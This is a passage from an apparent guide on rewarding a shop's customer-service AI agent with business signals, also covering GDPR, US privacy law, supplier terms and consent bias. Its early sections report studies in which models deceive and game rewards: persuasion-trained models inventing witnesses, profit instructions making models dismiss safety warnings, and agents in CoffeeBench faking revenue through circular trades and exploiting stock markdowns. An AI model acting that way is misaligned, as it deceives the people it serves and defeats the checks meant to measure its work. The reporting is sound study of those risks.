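| The list, the honest examples and the penalty | 72% and 61% fewer after training | The shift in belief grew by 31% and 49% |
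| Training to detect fabrications | Almost unchanged | Detection became nearly perfect |

By comparison, training on the plain prompt without a penalty had increased the shift in belief by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The penalties therefore made the models considerably less persuasive. Wei and colleagues attribute this to limited exploration, meaning that the penalised models found few effective honest strategies by themselves. The examples from GPT-5.4-mini helped with that, and the resulting balance between persuasion and honesty was comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

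The rules gradually lost their effect because breaking them still increased the reward. The model sometimes acknowledged in its written reasoning that certain strategies were forbidden, then used them in its argument anyway. An owner who writes "never invent a guarantee" in the agent's instructions, then trains it on sales alone, will probably see something similar.

The penalty changed the reward itself:

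reward = shift in belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

Leaving the format score aside, an honest argument that shifts the juror's belief by 0.5 earns 0.5. If the prosecutor adds one invented witness and raises the shift to 0.75, it earns 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, so the penalty makes the invention reduce its reward. Each misaligned strategy has to add more than 0.3 to the shift to increase the reward. The section on combining signals covers how to choose such a penalty for a mixed reward.

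The penalty counted each strategy once per game, however often the model used it, so inventing a second witness did not increase the penalty. This may partly explain why the penalty worked better against coercion, such as telling the juror what to believe, than against distortion, such as false claims. An owner would care more about distortion, and could reduce it by penalizing every false claim.

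To teach the model to detect fabrications, the researchers trained it on real evidence and false claims from its own arguments. The false claims were much shorter, so the researchers added real items with one detail altered and real items reworded, to stop the model from judging by length or style. The model learned to recognise fabrications almost perfectly but kept using misaligned strategies about as often as before, because recognising a false claim did not make the claim less profitable.

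The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as the juror, detected the misaligned strategies for the penalty and measured the results. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models learning to make arguments that avoided its detection, as happened with the weak judge in the rubric experiments. People who checked 30 transcripts, including some from penalised models, agreed with its verdicts 95% of the time, which is some reassurance. The broad pattern also held for a 14-billion-parameter model and with a different model as the juror, but the experiment did not test persuasion of real people.

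Neither study trained a model on a real firm's revenue. El and Zou rewarded the choices of simulated customers, and Wei and colleagues rewarded the beliefs of simulated jurors. The companies discussed earlier did train on real users, but the rewards they have described came from resolved queries at Intercom, responses to edits at Cursor and thumbs ratings at OpenAI. An owner who wants to use revenue therefore has to reason from simulations. A revenue reward that ignored returns would, like the reward based on jurors' beliefs, not depend on whether the agent's claims were true.

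### What a profit instruction does

The remaining evidence comes from models whose weights did not change. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (Eric So, 2026) tested how an ordinary business instruction affects a model's judgment of safety problems. Eight reasoning models from different developers played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of household cleaning products. In each trial, the model received one document with an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring explanation from a company expert. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the threshold for telling the board.

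In some of the 3,600 trials, the model's instructions included a short extra paragraph that made maximising profitability the primary objective but also warned against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. Another version described the consequences of each mistake.

| Instructions | Trials in which the model recommended telling the board | Change in judgments that dismissed the risk |
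|---|---|---|
| No objective | 74.4% | — |
| Maximise profitability | 60.5% | +6.8 points |
| Maximise profitability, with the costs of both mistakes | 66.0% | +5.4 points |

Nearly all the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk, with or without the profit objective. With the objective, the share of reasoning traces arguing that escalating would save money, for example because an investigation costs less than a lawsuit, fell from 56.0% to 46.1%. The share that used profit as a reason to dismiss the concern rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. The models also rated the same risks as less severe when they had the objective.

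Gentler wording did not help much in a follow-up with four models. Telling the models to maximise profit, without the warnings about mistakes, raised dismissive judgments by 8.3 points. Asking for "sound business judgment" without mentioning profit raised them by 7.2 points. Asking for both profit and safety raised them by 6.4 points, though that result was borderline statistically significant. Telling the models to prioritise safety alone made almost no difference (+0.6 points).

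The cases were ambiguous, so the study measures how the models' judgment changed, not how often they were wrong. A model that reports three quarters of borderline cases to the board may be reporting too many. When the danger was clear, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model escalated whatever its instructions. Three of the eight models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, hardly changed even in the ambiguous cases. The models were fairly small or old by the standards of late 2026. In a small preliminary test, the effect mostly disappeared in one of the most susceptible models, OpenAI's o4-mini, when it reasoned for longer.

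The shop's specification includes a profit goal, so the same shift could affect its agent. If a customer mentions in passing that her boots slip on wet rock, the goal might make the agent a little more willing to accept the maker's assurance that this is normal and a little less willing to pass her message on. The owner could avoid relying on the agent's judgment by having a program send any message about a fall or an injury to support staff.

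### Running a simulated business

Simulations of whole businesses show what stronger agents do over hundreds of decisions. The simulations count profit differently, which affects what misconduct they can reveal.

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending-machine business and tries to make a profit over a long period. Wei and colleagues cite the company's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 as evidence that a leading model can use misaligned tactics on suppliers to get a better price. However, a language model plays the suppliers, and it may reward promises that a real supplier would ignore.

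Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, raise that objection to Vending-Bench and build their simulation mostly from explicit rules. Their agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million, and its score is the cash it has at the end. A customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum she would accept at that price. The agent therefore has less scope to win customers by lying, which makes a good score better evidence of business skill but makes the simulation less useful for testing whether an agent would lie. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than $1 million, and all the models did worse than a simple rule-based program.

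Cash on the final day, like a shop's monthly revenue, leaves out later effects, so an agent could raise its score by cutting support and development shortly before the end.

### Hitting a target by trading in circles

The clearest misconduct appeared when researchers replaced a general goal with a fixed target. Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, built a small coffee market with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an AI agent. They work at Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, and the accountancy firm KPMG AZSA. The score is net income, which the simulation computes from its own records:

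net income = revenue − cost of goods sold − operating costs − interest paid + interest received

At the end of a run, the simulation also marks down unsold stock to the lower of its cost and its recent market price. In 90-day runs where the agents only had to maximise net income, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, about $15,900, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. The researchers recorded no misconduct in these runs, and no agent under test messaged its rival roaster.

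The researchers then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue over 30 days, more than any model had reached in this market without a target. Under the instructions, an agent that missed the target would be replaced, profit was irrelevant, and the method was up to the agent. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and the model running the other varied. On the first day, Astra proposed a circular trade, in which two firms sell each other similar goods at an inflated price so that both can report revenue. When the other roaster was also Astra, each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 in sales and had as much coffee as before.

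Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced the same target but declined such offers, replying that the swap would create revenue with no real economic substance. The other models often accepted.

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target, unsold stock not marked down | Net-income target, unsold stock marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
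| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The net-income columns, where the target was $8,000, show why moving from revenue to profit isn't enough. In one run, each Astra agent sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, though it had cost about $7. Under ordinary accounting rules, each sale counted as income immediately. Each agent recorded the coffee it bought as $12,000 of stock, which would become a cost only when sold or used. Both agents therefore reported a profit of nearly $12,000. One later refused real orders from retailers because filling them meant roasting the $12,000 kilogram, which would have turned it into a cost.

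Marking down unsold stock made most of these trades pointless. The two Astra agents then exploited the market price used for the markdown. Before the end of the run, they stopped selling speciality coffee to the retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the markdown allowed.

The counts are rough because each pairing had only three 30-day runs. The target was also extreme, and the instructions almost encouraged tricks. Still, these were current models, and they devised the schemes without any training on revenue. A training signal that counted such trades as sales would have reinforced the schemes.

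One extra sentence stopped the inflated trades between the two Astra agents in all six runs. Three runs used a warning that an auditor would review every transaction and report any that was not at a market price, and three used a statement that booking revenue without economic substance was fraud. The agents instead pursued the revenue target by selling real coffee below cost. Average revenue fell from about $34,500 to about $17,300, still short of the target, and the tested roaster went from a profit of $187 to a loss of $2,065 with the audit warning and $3,896 with the fraud statement. The added sentence removed the fraud but left the bad target in place, just as a shop agent with a monthly sales target could break no rules and still give away the profit in discounts.

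## Which user, customer and employee data may be used

The training experiments with buyers and jurors used simulated people, who have no privacy to protect. A shop that trains its agent on real chats, ratings, orders and refunds uses records about its customers and sometimes its staff. Even if it collected all of those records lawfully, it may have no right to train on them.

The owner has to answer five questions about each source of data:

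1. Whose data is it?
2. What did the shop collect it for?
3. What legal basis covers training?
4. Which contracts limit what the shop and its suppliers may do with it?
5. Can the person withdraw it?

Which data may be used depends largely on where the customers live. The EU has one general law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any shop that offers goods to people in the EU, wherever the shop is based. The UK has kept a similar law. The US has a federal ban on deceptive business practices, differing privacy laws in some states, and special rules for health and finance.

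### A new purpose for old records

The purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to use it later in ways that are incompatible with them. The customer with the leaking boots gave the shop her order number and told it about her trip so that it could sort out her boots, and training an agent on the conversation is a further purpose.

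The shop can still use her data for the new purpose if she consents, or if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors to weigh when judging compatibility. The answers differ depending on whether the shop trains its own agent or lets a software vendor train a model that the vendor sells to everyone.

| Factor | Training the shop's own agent | Training the vendor's general model |
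|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both concern answering the shop's customers | Weak |
| Context and relationship | She knows the shop and may expect it to learn from complaints | She has probably never heard of the vendor |
| Nature of the data | Mostly harmless, unless she mentions her health | The same |
| Consequences for her | Small, if the agent can't repeat her details | Larger, because strangers will use the model |
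| Safeguards | The shop can remove names and limit access | The shop depends on the vendor's safeguards |

The GDPR sets no weights or pass mark for these factors, so the owner has to write down a judgement that a regulator could later reject. The case for training the shop's own agent looks defensible on most rows, while the case for training the vendor's model looks weak on most. Either way, the shop must tell customers about the new purpose before training starts.

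### Consent or legitimate interests

Any use of personal data also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The shop's basis for answering customers is its contract with them, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, advised in 2019 that the contract basis does not generally extend to improving a service. A recital of the GDPR suggests that a compatible reuse can rely on the original basis, but an owner who relies only on this has no fallback if a regulator finds the purposes incompatible. The realistic choices are consent and legitimate interests.

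Consent is the clearer of the two. The customer must agree freely to this particular use, by a deliberate action such as ticking an empty box. She must be able to withdraw her consent at any time, as easily as she gave it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful, but the shop must stop using her record.

A company may use personal data without consent on the basis of legitimate interests if it meets three strict conditions, explained in European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*. The company must name an interest that is lawful, real and precisely stated. It must show that it needs the data, meaning that no suitable alternative would intrude less. It must also show that the person's rights do not outweigh the interest. The company carries the burden of proof for all three.

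The purpose must be specific enough for the owner to test, such as "reducing the number of customers who have to write twice about the same fault". "Improving our AI" is too vague to pass. The necessity condition then requires the owner to establish whether simulated customers, or conversations written by staff, would teach the agent just as well. They might for tone, but they probably wouldn't for product advice, because simulated customers don't use the products.

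In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) accepted that legitimate interests can support developing and deploying AI models, judged case by case. One of its examples is a conversational agent that assists users, which is close to the shop's project. The balance depends partly on what people reasonably expect, and the Board considers that a paragraph in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to create that expectation. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, safeguards that can tip the balance include pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes, and an unconditional opt-out available from the outset.

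The Board did not examine whether reusing data for training is compatible with the original purpose, so an owner who relies on the opinion still has to do the five-factor test. The higher regional court in Cologne has since applied the legitimate-interests test to a much larger company, Meta. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, it refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Training on public posts is easier to justify than training on private chats with a shop.

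Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of data, including health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. To use these, a company needs a separate exception, such as explicit consent. A legitimate interest is not enough. The shop doesn't ask customers about their health, but a customer choosing boots may well mention diabetes or a recent operation. The EU's top court held in a 2023 case against Meta that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on using sensitive data covers the whole set. The shop should therefore filter out such remarks before chats reach the training data, and drop any conversation it can't filter reliably.

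### Who controls the data

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The shop is the controller of its chats. A vendor that runs the agent for the shop is normally a processor and may use the chats only on the shop's documented instructions.

A vendor that uses the same chats to improve a model for all its clients is using them for its own purpose. Under Article 28(10), it then counts as a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The shop also needs a legal basis for disclosing its customers' data to another company for that company's purposes. A clause in the vendor's standard terms that lets it "improve its services" can bring this about without the shop owner noticing.

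Data can still be personal after names are replaced with codes, which many owners do not expect. In 2025 the EU's top court held, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's bank resolution board, that coded data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), such data may fall outside the GDPR for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone, but not for the controller or its processors. If the shop codes its chats and sends them to a vendor that trains a model under the shop's instructions, both are still handling personal data.

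Free text is also difficult to pseudonymise. A chat without a name may still mention details that could together identify the customer, such as a size 38 wide fitting, a village in Wales and a walking holiday that starts on Friday.

### When a model has learned from unlawful data

The EDPB holds that privacy problems can persist after training, even though a model stores numbers and not conversations. In its view, models trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous, and regulators must check case by case. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's data from it, whether by deliberate attack or by ordinary questions.

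How unlawful training affects a model's later use depends on who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* describes three scenarios that the Board considered. If the company that trained the model also runs it, and the model still contains personal data, regulators must decide whether training and running it are separate purposes and how far the breach affects the later use. If another company deploys the model, it should have reasonably checked that the developer did not break the law. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its operation, although the GDPR still covers any new personal data that users type in.

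The shop could train its own agent or buy someone else's. Regulators can fine a company, order it to delete the unlawful data or, in serious cases, order it to delete the model.

### The GDPR changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding provisions on AI to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Draft Article 88c recognised that a company may develop and operate AI for legitimate interests. According to European Law Blog, the Cypriot presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, kept the article in February 2026 but in May reduced it to a recital, an explanatory passage in the preamble. The Irish presidency restored it in September as Article 88 bis.

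The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed a joint position. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations between the governments and Parliament can't begin until it does, and they were still pending on 24 November (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). The existing GDPR applies in the meantime.

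Commentators disagree about what Article 88 bis would change. According to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI*, developing or running an AI system is not in itself a legitimate interest under the text, so a company would still have to explain why it needs the data, what alternatives it considered and how it weighed the effects on people. Max Schrems, founder of the privacy campaign group noyb, calls the article a "digital expropriation of Europeans". He argues in noyb's *AI* (2026) that AI companies' profits would typically override people's right to privacy.

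That reading is hard to reconcile with the proviso that TecnoAndroid describes. But noyb has a point about the safeguards, since the Council's text refers to the right to object and the general duty to protect data, which already apply to any company. European Law Blog, writing about the draft of 2 October, is more measured. It expects the three-part test to survive, but worries that lawmakers would answer part of it in advance for a whole technology, which could influence the rest of the assessment.

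The clause could help the shop, because "operation" covers what customers type into a running agent as well as the data used to build it. But customers would have less protection than under the Commission's draft, which gave them an unconditional right to object. The Council relies instead on the ordinary right in Article 21, under which a person objects on grounds relating to her own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. The shop would still be wise to offer an unconditional opt-out, since that also strengthens the case for legitimate interests.

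The Council would also create a limited exception for sensitive data in AI development. Under a recital in the October draft, the exception does not cover data that people give directly to an AI system while using it, so using a customer's remark about her diabetes would still need explicit consent. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the governments refused. The governments also want the Commission to study whether the duties are proportionate for small and medium-sized firms, which might eventually help a shop of this size.

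A separate part of the package, which amends the EU's AI Act, is already law. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. In the user data section of the Commission's template, the provider states whether it trained on users' interactions with the model or on data from its other services, and describes those services in general terms. The owner can check the summary before choosing a supplier, but a customer can't tell from it whether the provider used her conversation.

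The shop would not normally have to publish such a summary itself. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Since August 2026, however, the shop has had to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system.

### American rules

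The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 its staff warned that a company may be breaking the law if it starts training AI on customers' data and tells them only through a retroactive edit to its privacy policy. The warning was a blog post with no legal force of its own, but it rests on older cases. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading course, for applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one.

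If the shop's old policy promised to use chats "only to handle your order", a new policy can cover new chats, but the owner should get customers' agreement before training on the old ones.

Several FTC settlements have required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo-storage company, agreed to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW agreed to delete algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of using customers' videos to train algorithms without consent, and the settlement required Ring to delete models derived from videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. Because these companies settled, it is unclear whether a court would grant the FTC's demands.

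State laws add to this. California's privacy act gives people the right to delete their data and opt out of its sale, and requires businesses to use it only in ways people would reasonably expect. The act applies only to businesses that pass certain thresholds, such as having roughly $26 million in annual revenue or handling the personal data of 100,000 consumers or households, so a small shop may be exempt. Unlike most state privacy laws, it also covers employees.

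California's wiretapping law has no such threshold and may be the bigger risk. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to several large companies sued over Google software that listened to customer-service calls and helped staff respond. A federal judge let the case go ahead because, on her reading of the law, it was enough that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as training its models, even if it never did. A shop that uses a vendor's chat agent should therefore want a contract that forbids the vendor from reusing conversations.

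The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them, so it doesn't apply to a boot shop. Washington State's My Health My Data Act requires ordinary businesses to get consent for many uses of health information, and people can sue under it. A Seattle customer's remark about her foot operation may therefore be covered. Federal financial privacy rules apply to banks and lenders. If the shop issued its own credit card, those rules would apply to it too, and repayment records should stay out of the reward.

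### What the suppliers' terms allow

The law limits which data may be used, and contracts add further limits. AI companies generally treat consumer accounts and business accounts differently. This is how four of them handled training in the terms they published up to late 2025. They revise their terms often, so an owner should check the current ones before signing.

| Company | Consumer accounts | Business accounts | Submitted ratings |
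|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | No training by default | May train on the whole conversation behind a rating, even if the user has opted out |
| Anthropic | Trains if the user allows it, with the switch initially set to allow; keeps those chats for up to five years, others for about 30 days | No training by default | Keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
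| Google | Uses Gemini app chats while activity saving is on; keeps chats that people have reviewed for up to three years | No training on paid API content by default; free API content is available for it outside the EEA, the UK and Switzerland | May use the feedback and the conversation attached to it |
| Cursor | Trains on code, prompts and editor actions unless privacy mode is on | Privacy mode on by default for teams | Acceptances and edits count as usage data, so privacy mode governs them |

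Users who have opted out of training may not realise that pressing thumbs-down on a wrong answer can send the AI company the whole conversation. The companies disclose this, and people who give feedback presumably want somebody to read it. But a support worker who pastes a customer's complaint into a personal ChatGPT account and rates the reply may be sharing the customer's data as well as her own. The shop should give staff business accounts and forbid them to use personal ones for customers' messages.

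If the shop sends each draft reply to another company's judge model for scoring, that company receives the customer's message too. Its contract with the shop should bar it from training on the text and require it to delete the text promptly.

Suppliers also limit what customers may do with a model's output. OpenAI's terms prohibit using output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar clauses. A judge model's score is an output, so training an agent on such scores could fall under these clauses. A general customer-service model that a vendor sells to many firms plausibly competes with ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether an agent that sells boots does.

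OpenAI's business terms have included exceptions for fine-tuning its own models and for classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute. A reward model that only sorts replies into good and bad might fit the second exception, but an agent trained on its labels might not.

The shop can ask the supplier for written permission or use a judge with an open licence. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Scale AI experiments, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no such clause. The owner could then keep a restricted commercial model as the reference judge, whose scores never feed into training. This use is much safer under these clauses, but the contract still needs to be checked.

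### Recording people at work

Employees can supply training data too, and the biggest reported case of 2026 is Meta's. *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) describes how, in April, the company told its US employees that it would install software called the Model Capability Initiative on their work computers. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional screenshots. Meta wanted examples of ordinary computer use because its agents struggled with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. When employees asked to opt out, the company refused.

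A Meta spokesperson said that the company would use the employee data only for training and that safeguards protected sensitive content, according to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*. Meta also promised that managers would have no access to the data. More than 1,800 employees still signed a petition to end the programme, according to Mathur (2026), in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*. Employees feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements, at a time when Meta was planning to cut a tenth of its workforce.

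Politis' *Στα κάγκελα οι εργαζόμενοι της Meta* reports that some of Meta's British staff began a drive to join the union United Tech and Allied Workers, and that one of the union's organisers accused the company of making staff train systems meant to replace them. Hale's *'We have heard your concerns'* (2026) reports that in June Meta let employees request pauses of up to half an hour, or a permanent exclusion that it was unlikely to grant to everyone.

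The promised safeguards failed within weeks. On 22 June Meta paused the programme because anyone in the company could read sensitive employee data, as The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* reports. In September the programme was still suspended, and Meta said participation would be optional if it returned. The company hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

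Meta never included its staff in Europe in the tracking. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* reports that Valerio De Stefano, a law scholar at York University in Canada, thinks the practice would probably breach the GDPR. Consent would be a weak legal basis in Europe, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Recording every keystroke would also be hard to justify as necessary. In Germany, a works council (elected staff representatives) has a say over any technical system that can monitor employees. The AI Act also bans emotion recognition at work, with narrow exceptions, so the shop could not reward its agent for how relaxed support staff sounded on calls.

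American employers have much more freedom to monitor staff who have been told about it. Carolan points out, though, that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act addresses the main grievance at Meta, that workers were producing data for systems that could make their jobs redundant. Those laws protect individuals' data, and a company could comply with both and still use workers' data this way.

European workers might also find it harder to discover what data their employer has collected about them. A European Trade Union Institute study, summarised in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage, concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. Under the Council's version, a company could treat such requests as excessive if it could show abusive intent, as when people send many near-identical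 requests solely to harm it. Whether that would affect genuine campaigns by staff depends on how regulators apply it.

The work that contractors hand over may belong to somebody else. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training-data company, were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs, after removing confidential and personal details. A contractor who once wrote returns policies for another retailer may have no right to supply them, even if she removes the names. If the shop hires people to write example conversations, it should ask them to write new ones.

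### The shop's records, source by source

The table applies the five questions to an EU customer and an agent that the shop trains only for its own use. It is a starting point for a lawyer's review.

| Source | Whose data, and why the shop has it | Basis for training | Contracts to check | How a person withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | The customer's, and a staff member's if one took over; to answer questions | Legitimate interests, with clear notice and sensitive remarks filtered out | The vendor and the judge's supplier may not train on them | Opt-out at any time, without giving a reason |
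| Ratings | The customer's; to check the service | Consent, which the shop requests on the rating form | The supplier of the rating tool may not reuse the conversation | One click, as easy as agreeing |
| Orders | The customer's; to deliver goods and keep accounts | Legitimate interests, for outcomes such as "kept" or "returned" | Payment providers' rules keep card details out | The shop drops the order from training but keeps the record that tax law requires |
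| Refunds | The customer's; to settle a claim | Legitimate interests for the amount, date and policy result; written reasons need the same filter as chats | The same as for orders | The same as for orders |
| Staff replies and rankings | The employee's, and the customer's if a reply mentions her; to serve customers | Legitimate interests, after consulting staff and ruling out use in appraisals | Employment terms and any works council agreement | Exclusion on request, with no penalty |

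For American customers, the owner should first check the privacy policy that was in force when the shop collected each record. The owner should leave out records collected before the policy mentioned training, unless the customers agree.

Orders and refunds are the easiest data to justify using, because the shop can calculate the reward from whether a customer kept her boots, without her name, address or card number. But the shop can't credit the agent for that result unless it links the order to the conversation that led to it. Anyone with access to the link can trace the conversation back to her, so the shop should store the link separately and delete it after calculating the reward.

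## What consent and privacy limits do to the signal

A shop that follows these rules trains on fewer records than it holds. The missing records are rarely a random sample, so leaving them out changes what the agent learns. Customers who agree to training may want different things from those who refuse, and some refunds arrive after the shop has deleted the chat that led to them.

### When the people who agree are different

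Suppose 30% of a shop's customers allow training on their data. The agent can handle a complaint in two ways. Behaviour A is a short reply that assumes the customer knows what the shop sells, and behaviour B explains the options.

| Customers | Share | Pleased by A | Pleased by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow training | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Refuse | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| Everyone | 100% | 62.5% | 71.5% |

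The trainer sees only the top row, so training favours A, which pleases nine fewer customers in every hundred than B would. More ratings from the same kind of customer would only measure the top row more precisely. The size of the error follows a simple rule:

consenters' average − everyone's average = share who refuse × (consenters' average − refusers' average)

This gives 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 points for A and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 for B. If the gaps stayed the same as more people consented, A would really be better than B once consent passed 75%.

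Consent rates vary with how an organisation asks. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review of research that reuses health records, found an average consent rate of 84% where people had to opt in, and 96.8% in the one study that let them opt out. Shoppers may consent less often to a boot shop using their data than patients do to medical research.

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes ratings as "missing not at random", because users choose what to rate. In a simulation, *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) found that ignoring this early on made later recommendations more lopsided, and that statistical corrections reduced the effect.

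The usual correction is reweighting. Suppose the difference between consenters and refusers comes entirely from how long they have been customers.

| Customers | Share | Allow training | Pleased by A | Pleased by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 45% | 53% | 90% | 77% |
| Newcomers | 55% | 11% | 40% | 67% |

These figures produce the totals in the earlier table. The trainer divides each rating by that group's chance of consenting, so a regular's rating counts about 1.9 times and a newcomer's about 9.2 times. The weighted averages are 62.5% for A and 71.5% for B, which is correct. *USM* (2024) uses the same approach for surveys in a recommendation feed, with a separate model that estimates each user's chance of answering.

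Reweighting makes the result noisier. Of every 100 customers, 24 regulars and 6 newcomers agree to training, and by a standard formula their 30 weighted ratings carry about as much information as 17 equally weighted ones. The trainer should use the weights when fitting a model that predicts ratings, or sample newcomers' messages more often. Multiplying all the rewards for one newcomer's message by its weight of 9.2 has no effect, because GRPO rescales each group's advantages. An agent that can see who is new could do better still by giving A to regulars and B to newcomers, which would please about 77% of customers.

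Reweighting works only if the shop records whatever explains the difference between consenters and refusers, both like the same things within each group, and some people in every group consent. If the real difference is trust in the shop, which no record shows, weighting by purchase history could wrongly leave A ahead, and the trainer couldn't detect the mistake from the ratings. Without assumptions about the refusers, the trainer knows only that A pleases between 24% and 94% of customers and B between 22.5% and 92.5%.

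If the shop assigns A and B at random to all its customers, it can compare total returns under A and B among those who refused training, without reading their chats. A large difference in B's favour would be a warning against training on the consenters' ratings.

### A refund that arrives after the chat has gone

Suppose a shop deletes chats after 30 days, and a customer gets a refund on day 90 because her boots leak. The accounts still show the refund, but the trainer can't use it to correct the agent without the text of the conversation.

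The shop could store an early score, use a surrogate that predicts the late result, or keep the chat linked to the order by a code instead of a name. The invented figures below compare these options for two versions of the agent, per 100 sales.

| | Quick advice | Careful advice | Version ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early score: refunds by day 30 | 6 | 8 | Quick |
| Surrogate: early refunds plus 50% | 9 | 12 | Quick |
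| Coded link: refunds by day 90 | 15 | 10 | Careful |

The early score requires the least data, but it can't reflect a leak that appears in the second month. The surrogate is based on last year's pattern, in which late refunds were half as common as early ones. That pattern doesn't hold for either version here, because quick advice causes a fault that takes longer to show. A better surrogate would need an early sign of that fault, such as questions about damp socks.

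Only the coded link ranks the versions correctly, but coded chats are still personal data, and the shop has to justify keeping them for longer. It can keep only the code, the agent's version and a few facts about the advice, such as "recommended model 14, didn't ask about terrain". That is enough to compare versions or improve a surrogate, but not to train the agent on its wording. The shop could also ask some customers to let it keep their full chats for 90 days, but those customers would be volunteers, so the consent problem would return.

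### Keeping the data where it is

A software vendor that trains the agent for many shops could have each shop calculate the reward on its own computers and send back only a score. The vendor would then never see orders or refunds, but it also couldn't check them. Cursor found through monitoring that its agent was avoiding risky edits, and a vendor that sees only scores would find such a habit harder to explain.

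Sending only the number doesn't hide the conversation either. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, point out that the policy reads the prompt on every attempt and that the update then changes its weights. For the shop, the prompt is the customer's message.

Federated training keeps the messages at the shops too. The vendor sends each shop the current model, each shop trains its copy on its own chats, and the vendor combines the changes to the weights. *Fed-GRPO* (2026) gives more weight to sites whose rewards vary more, because their attempts give a stronger learning signal. On mathematics tasks, the method performed nearly as well as training on pooled data, and it cut communication 32-fold without loss. This result may not carry over to customers' preferences, which differ more between shops than correct answers to mathematics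 problems do. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) studies federated training on preferences. Weighting sites by how much their rewards vary could also create a bias, since a shop with many similar customers might get less weight than a small one with mixed results.

Weight changes can still reveal something about the chats behind them, so federated training often needs a further protection.

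### Adding noise on purpose

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

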